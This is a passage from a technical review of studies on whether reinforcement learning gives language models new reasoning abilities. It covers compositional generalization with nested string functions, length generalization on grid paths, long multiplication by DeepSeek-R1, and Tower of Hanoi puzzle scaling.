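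The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

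A model given many attempts is also more likely to guess a correct answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school math problems from GSM8K that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning produced by the models trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

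This is good evidence that training did not produce new skills on these benchmarks, but the base models could already solve many of the problems, so there was little need for new skills.

### Learning to nest string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that models could not have practised in pretraining. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes adjacent repeats, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another appends the reversed string, so "tiheas" becomes "tiheassaehit". Applying the two functions to "tiheass" in the opposite order gives "tiheasaehit", so a model has to follow the order in which they are nested.

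Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed. They then divided the functions into two sets, used one for a second round of training, and tested the model on compositions of functions from the other. The test compositions were new to the model, although it had learned every function in them.

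The second round had three main versions. Two used reinforcement learning, one on pairs of nested functions and the other on single functions. The third used rejection fine-tuning on the nested pairs, which trained the model only to imitate its own correct solutions.

| Second round of training | Two functions | Three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
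| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%. The model in the last row of the table evidently had trouble with nesting itself, since errors on single functions cannot explain its accuracy. It got about 90% of single functions right, and independent errors at that rate would leave 81% accuracy on two nested functions.

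The model's errors support this reading. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the model's answers to problems with three functions. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards, this error disappeared, and 55% of answers failed because of a mistake inside a single function.

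Part of the improvement may come from recovering an ability the model already had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had surely seen nested function calls in ordinary code, but the first round of training contained only single functions, which may have taught it to stop after one. Rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions should have corrected this too, but it helped far less.

The new skill also weakened as the number of functions grew. Accuracy on two functions was 64%, which corresponds to 80% per function. At that rate, accuracy would have been 51% on three functions and 41% on four, but it was 27% and 15%. A general procedure with a steady error rate would therefore have done better, although some functions double the length of the string, which can make later steps harder.

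Yuan and colleagues also tested the models with up to about 1,000 attempts. The trained model's advantage shrank with more attempts on pairs of functions, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but grew on deeper compositions. With five functions, the gap widened from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25. Yuan and colleagues take this as clear evidence of a new skill.

The gap in pass@k between the trained and untrained models can widen with more attempts even if training teaches no new method. If training only reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% in a 1,000-step calculation, accuracy on one attempt rises from almost zero to 37%. With 1,000 attempts, the untrained model has a 4% chance of succeeding at least once, while the trained model is practically certain to, so the gap grows from 37 points to 96. The change in error types is therefore better evidence for Yuan and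 colleagues' conclusion than the pass@k curves.

The skill transferred to Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown scored about 17% with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and training that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. The string training did not help a model that hadn't learned the basics. With four numbers, the best model scored only about 6%.

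### What the training has to contain

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their benchmark distinguishes three kinds of generalization in mathematics:

- Exploratory generalization applies a known method to harder problems of the same type.
- Compositional generalization combines methods learned separately.
- Transformative generalization requires a different method because the familiar one fails or becomes too laborious.

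To test compositional generalization, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two types of problem and tested it on problems that require both. Accuracy on the separate types rose strongly, but the gains rarely carried over to the combined problems. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for reinforcement learning on single functions, and both groups offer the same explanation, that such training doesn't reward combining skills.

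Some of OMEGA's combined problems also require more than the two skills trained separately. In one example, the training tasks are finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. Because x² + 1 has no real roots, a model that had mastered both training tasks would still need another idea. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that cannot be solved by applying two skills in sequence, so failure on them is weak evidence about simple nesting.

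When training includes combinations, models often improve on deeper ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. It trains models on these pairs and tests them on chains of three.

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
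| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose steps or only extend composition it has already learned. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped substantially if the earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

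Starting difficulty may explain why the results of *Select and Improve* conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, which the model could already solve at least sometimes given many attempts. *Select and Improve* began it with problems of three or more parts. If a model without composition examples almost never solved those, it would have received almost no reward to learn from. Repeating the finite-field experiment with two-part problems in the reinforcement learning stage would test this explanation.

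Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further and attribute compositional depth entirely to supervised training. In their program-writing task, a handful of examples that no shortcut could solve was enough to produce this depth, while ten times as many examples that shortcuts could solve had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the depth models had reached but did not increase it. The emphasis on shortcuts recalls the carry-flag rule in Shintani's models.

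*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* finds, by contrast, that reinforcement learning combines weak skills from the base model into procedures that the model then reuses. Rejection fine-tuning instead produced many shortcut-like steps, often invalid ones, which may be why imitating correct solutions worked so poorly for Yuan and colleagues. The success of reinforcement learning still depended on how pretraining had organized the basic skills, so pretraining has a large role in both views.

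Besides depth, the shape of a combination affects how hard it is. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represented Countdown solutions as trees to separate shape from length. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to problems with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. But they learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep ones, and they remained weaker on right-heavy expressions such as a − (b × (c + d)) than on others of the same depth. A procedure that treated every subexpression alike should not produce this difference. Right-heavy expressions may be harder because a model writing from left to right must commit to the first number before working out the rest.

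### Harder problems of a familiar type

OMEGA's exploratory tests come closer to measuring length generalization. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the two easiest levels of each problem type and tested it on harder ones. On logic grid puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points within the trained range and 53 points beyond it. In geometry, it rose by 31 points within the range and 8 points beyond it.

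Some gains barely extended beyond the difficulty levels used in training. For greatest common divisors, where the level roughly follows the number of digits in the answer, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4. On the transformative tests, accuracy was near zero in most settings before and after training.

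Sun and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model released in January 2025. They used problems on the rank of a matrix, which a solver can find with a fixed elimination procedure. Another model labelled each line of R1's failed attempts as a calculation, a guess about the answer, or something else. From the easiest level to the seventh, the share of text spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, while the share spent on guesses rose. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those at the easier levels.

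Accumulated slips can't easily explain this pattern, which resembles a return to heuristics when the full procedure becomes long. But the analysis covered only failed attempts. Failures on easy problems may be mostly rare slips in otherwise complete calculations, while on hard problems the model may have abandoned the procedure. The sample therefore changes with difficulty, and the figures do not measure how often R1 abandoned the procedure across all attempts.

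Checking can also introduce errors. In about 38% of wrong answers at the easiest level, a model had first reached the right answer and then changed it. Self-correction slows the accumulation of errors only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

### New maps and longer routes

It is difficult to tell what is new to a pretrained model. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, avoided this by training eight-layer transformers from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps. The model receives a start and an end point and writes the route as compass directions, without reasoning first. It learned which points are neighbours on every map by pretraining on random walks. It then learned shortest paths on one map and was tested on others.

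On new maps, the models found a shortest path more than 90% of the time when the path was no longer than those in training. They had therefore learned something that did not depend on particular places. Accuracy fell on longer paths, whether the map was new or familiar.

Tong, Ye and colleagues split each long path into two halves that were short enough for the trained range and tested the halves separately.

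| Steps in the path | Whole path correct | Both halves correct | Whole path correct when both halves are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 to 30 | 77.4% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| 31 to 40 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 58.9% |

When the model could solve both halves of one of the longest paths, it solved the whole path only 58.9% of the time. It should usually have succeeded if longer paths were harder only because they contain more difficult stretches. Untrained positions are also an unlikely cause, because the random walks in pretraining were much longer than the test paths. Tong, Ye and colleagues call the problem recursive instability, meaning that the learned rule becomes unreliable when the model applies it many more times than in training.

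The comparison somewhat overstates the fault, because splitting a path gives the model a point in the middle of a shortest route, which a model solving the whole path has to find itself. This help does not explain the sharp fall in the last column unless finding such a point becomes harder as the distance grows.

Reinforcement learning did not stop accuracy from falling on longer paths. The researchers started it from an early supervised model and continued for up to about 20 passes through the same data. Supervised training improved the model at first but then overfitted, and accuracy on long paths dropped. Reinforcement learning remained stable but never outperformed the best supervised model, and the two models made nearly identical kinds of error. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest helped both models, but accuracy still fell with path length. With ten samples, the reinforcement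 learning model only matched the supervised model's single-answer accuracy.

A small change in the training data helped far more. Adding examples of 32 or 34 steps, as only about 1% of the training set, raised accuracy on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Examples of 22 or 24 steps gave little benefit even at 12%, and examples of 80 steps made performance worse. Since 30 steps now fell within the model's trained range, the result shows that a few longer examples can extend that range, but it doesn't show that the model learned to go beyond it.

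These results seem to contradict the gains on nested string functions, but the two studies made different comparisons. Tong, Ye and colleagues trained their supervised model on perfect solutions, which an ordinary algorithm can supply for shortest paths, while Yuan and colleagues trained theirs only on its own successful attempts. The models in Yuan and colleagues' study also wrote out their reasoning, whereas the path models answered directly. The path study is therefore strong evidence that rewards alone do not produce a general procedure, but weaker evidence about reasoning training in its usual form.

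Other work on planning is similarly divided. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses a mathematical analysis of path finding to argue that reinforcement learning promotes generalization, while supervised training tends to produce memorization. It also finds that common reinforcement learning methods reduce the variety of a model's solutions. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that vision-language models reached a sharp limit in artificial mazes but had some success on real maps with paths longer than those in training. On SCAN's length split, Fu and Liu obtained at most a modest improvement.

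### DeepSeek-R1 multiplies long numbers

GPT-4 and other models of early 2023 often failed to multiply three-digit numbers. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on the same task. They used 40 pairs of numbers at each size and sampled six chains of thought per pair, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. R1 was always right on factors of up to six digits but almost always failed when they had more than 12.

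A constant error rate does not fit these two results well. Long multiplication of two six-digit numbers takes 36 single-digit products, so 240 attempts involve 8,640. If no attempt ends in a wrong answer, an uncorrected error rate much above 0.035% per single-digit product is unlikely. At that rate, R1 should still answer about 94% of problems correctly when both factors have 13 digits. Something else must become harder with length, such as keeping the digits aligned or adding the long partial results. R1 may also change its method.

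The token limit is not an obvious cause, since it allows about 190 tokens for each of the 169 single-digit products in a 13-digit problem. But R1 often rechecks the same work several times, and the limit leaves less room for that.

When R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits, accuracy first rose with the length of the chain of thought, then peaked and fell considerably. To explain the decline, Marjanović and colleagues suggest that R1 may keep trying after taking a wrong path, or may reject a correct solution while checking it. In the first case, the extra length results from the failure, so stopping R1 early would save tokens without producing more correct answers. Later tests on two other reasoning models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, also suggested a best length for mathematical problems.

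R1's success on multiplications up to six digits cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Its developers first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. For R1 itself, they combined two rounds of supervised training with two of reinforcement learning. The second supervised round started again from the base model and used about 800,000 examples. The training data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of these multiplications were longer than any in training.

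### Towers, boats and programs

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other three puzzles involve jumping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks.

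Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its two modes. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better, even when both could use the same number of tokens. On large ones, both scored zero. As puzzles approached the size at which scores fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that these models had not developed generalizable methods for planning.

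*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks. A constant error rate per move could produce such a drop, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a 1% chance of error per move would solve 53% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. Such a model would have learned the rule but would follow it unreliably. Giving it the algorithm in the prompt would not help much, which is consistent with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that doing so did little for the models they tested.

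Critics also objected that some puzzles had solutions too long to write out within the token limit. This objection applies to puzzles where the token limit divided by the number of moves is less than the number of tokens needed to write each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens available per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | About 250 |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 63 |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 16 |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 2 |

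The objection is decisive for 15 disks, since no model can think and write out a legal move in two tokens, but it is weak for eight or nine disks, where the decline began. A model might still avoid very long answers before it has to, which would fit the fall in reasoning length.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out a different flaw in the river puzzle, where some of the starting positions had no solution. Actors and their agents must cross in a boat that holds three people in the larger versions, which is impossible with six or more pairs, so zero accuracy on those cases is not evidence about a model's reasoning.

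*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The tests were preliminary, and the models could have recalled the recursive program, which is a standard textbook example. Still, the tests show that a model can write a general procedure that it cannot carry out in text.

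Carrying out a procedure and delegating it are different abilities. A model that sends two 50-digit numbers to a calculator only has to recognize the problem and copy the digits correctly. A model that writes a program must describe the steps correctly, but a computer then repeats them. Only a model that works through the digits itself has to apply the procedure reliably at every length. Whether a model delegates has a large effect on its scores, as Bie and colleagues found when one of their models could run code during long addition.

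R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025, so the sizes at which they failed should not be read as limits of models released in 2026. Such limits varied greatly even among the models of 2025, as Sinha and colleagues' running totals showed. Measuring a current model the same way would require switching off code and other tools, reporting accuracy for each number of digits or disks, and allowing enough tokens for a full written solution.

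### From better answers to changed weights

The evidence on reasoning training comes almost entirely from models' written output. Yuan and colleagues classified written errors, Sun and colleagues labelled lines of reasoning, and Yue and colleagues measured the probability a base model assigns to a trained model's solutions. None of these methods identifies the circuit that computes a reasoning step.

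Reasoning training could improve a model's written procedure and leave the heuristic ensemble in its weights unchanged, because the model can compute each written step with heuristics. Training could instead make the ensemble's weaker heuristics more precise, or replace the ensemble. All three changes could produce the same gain in accuracy.

These studies do not compare a model's arithmetic circuits before and after reasoning training, so they do not test for consolidation in the weights, even where behaviour improves. Llama-3.1-8B would suit such a comparison. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the original model that do much of its addition, and Yue and colleagues tested a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Switching off the same neurons in the trained version, both when it answers directly and when it writes out its steps, would show whether it still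 depends on them.
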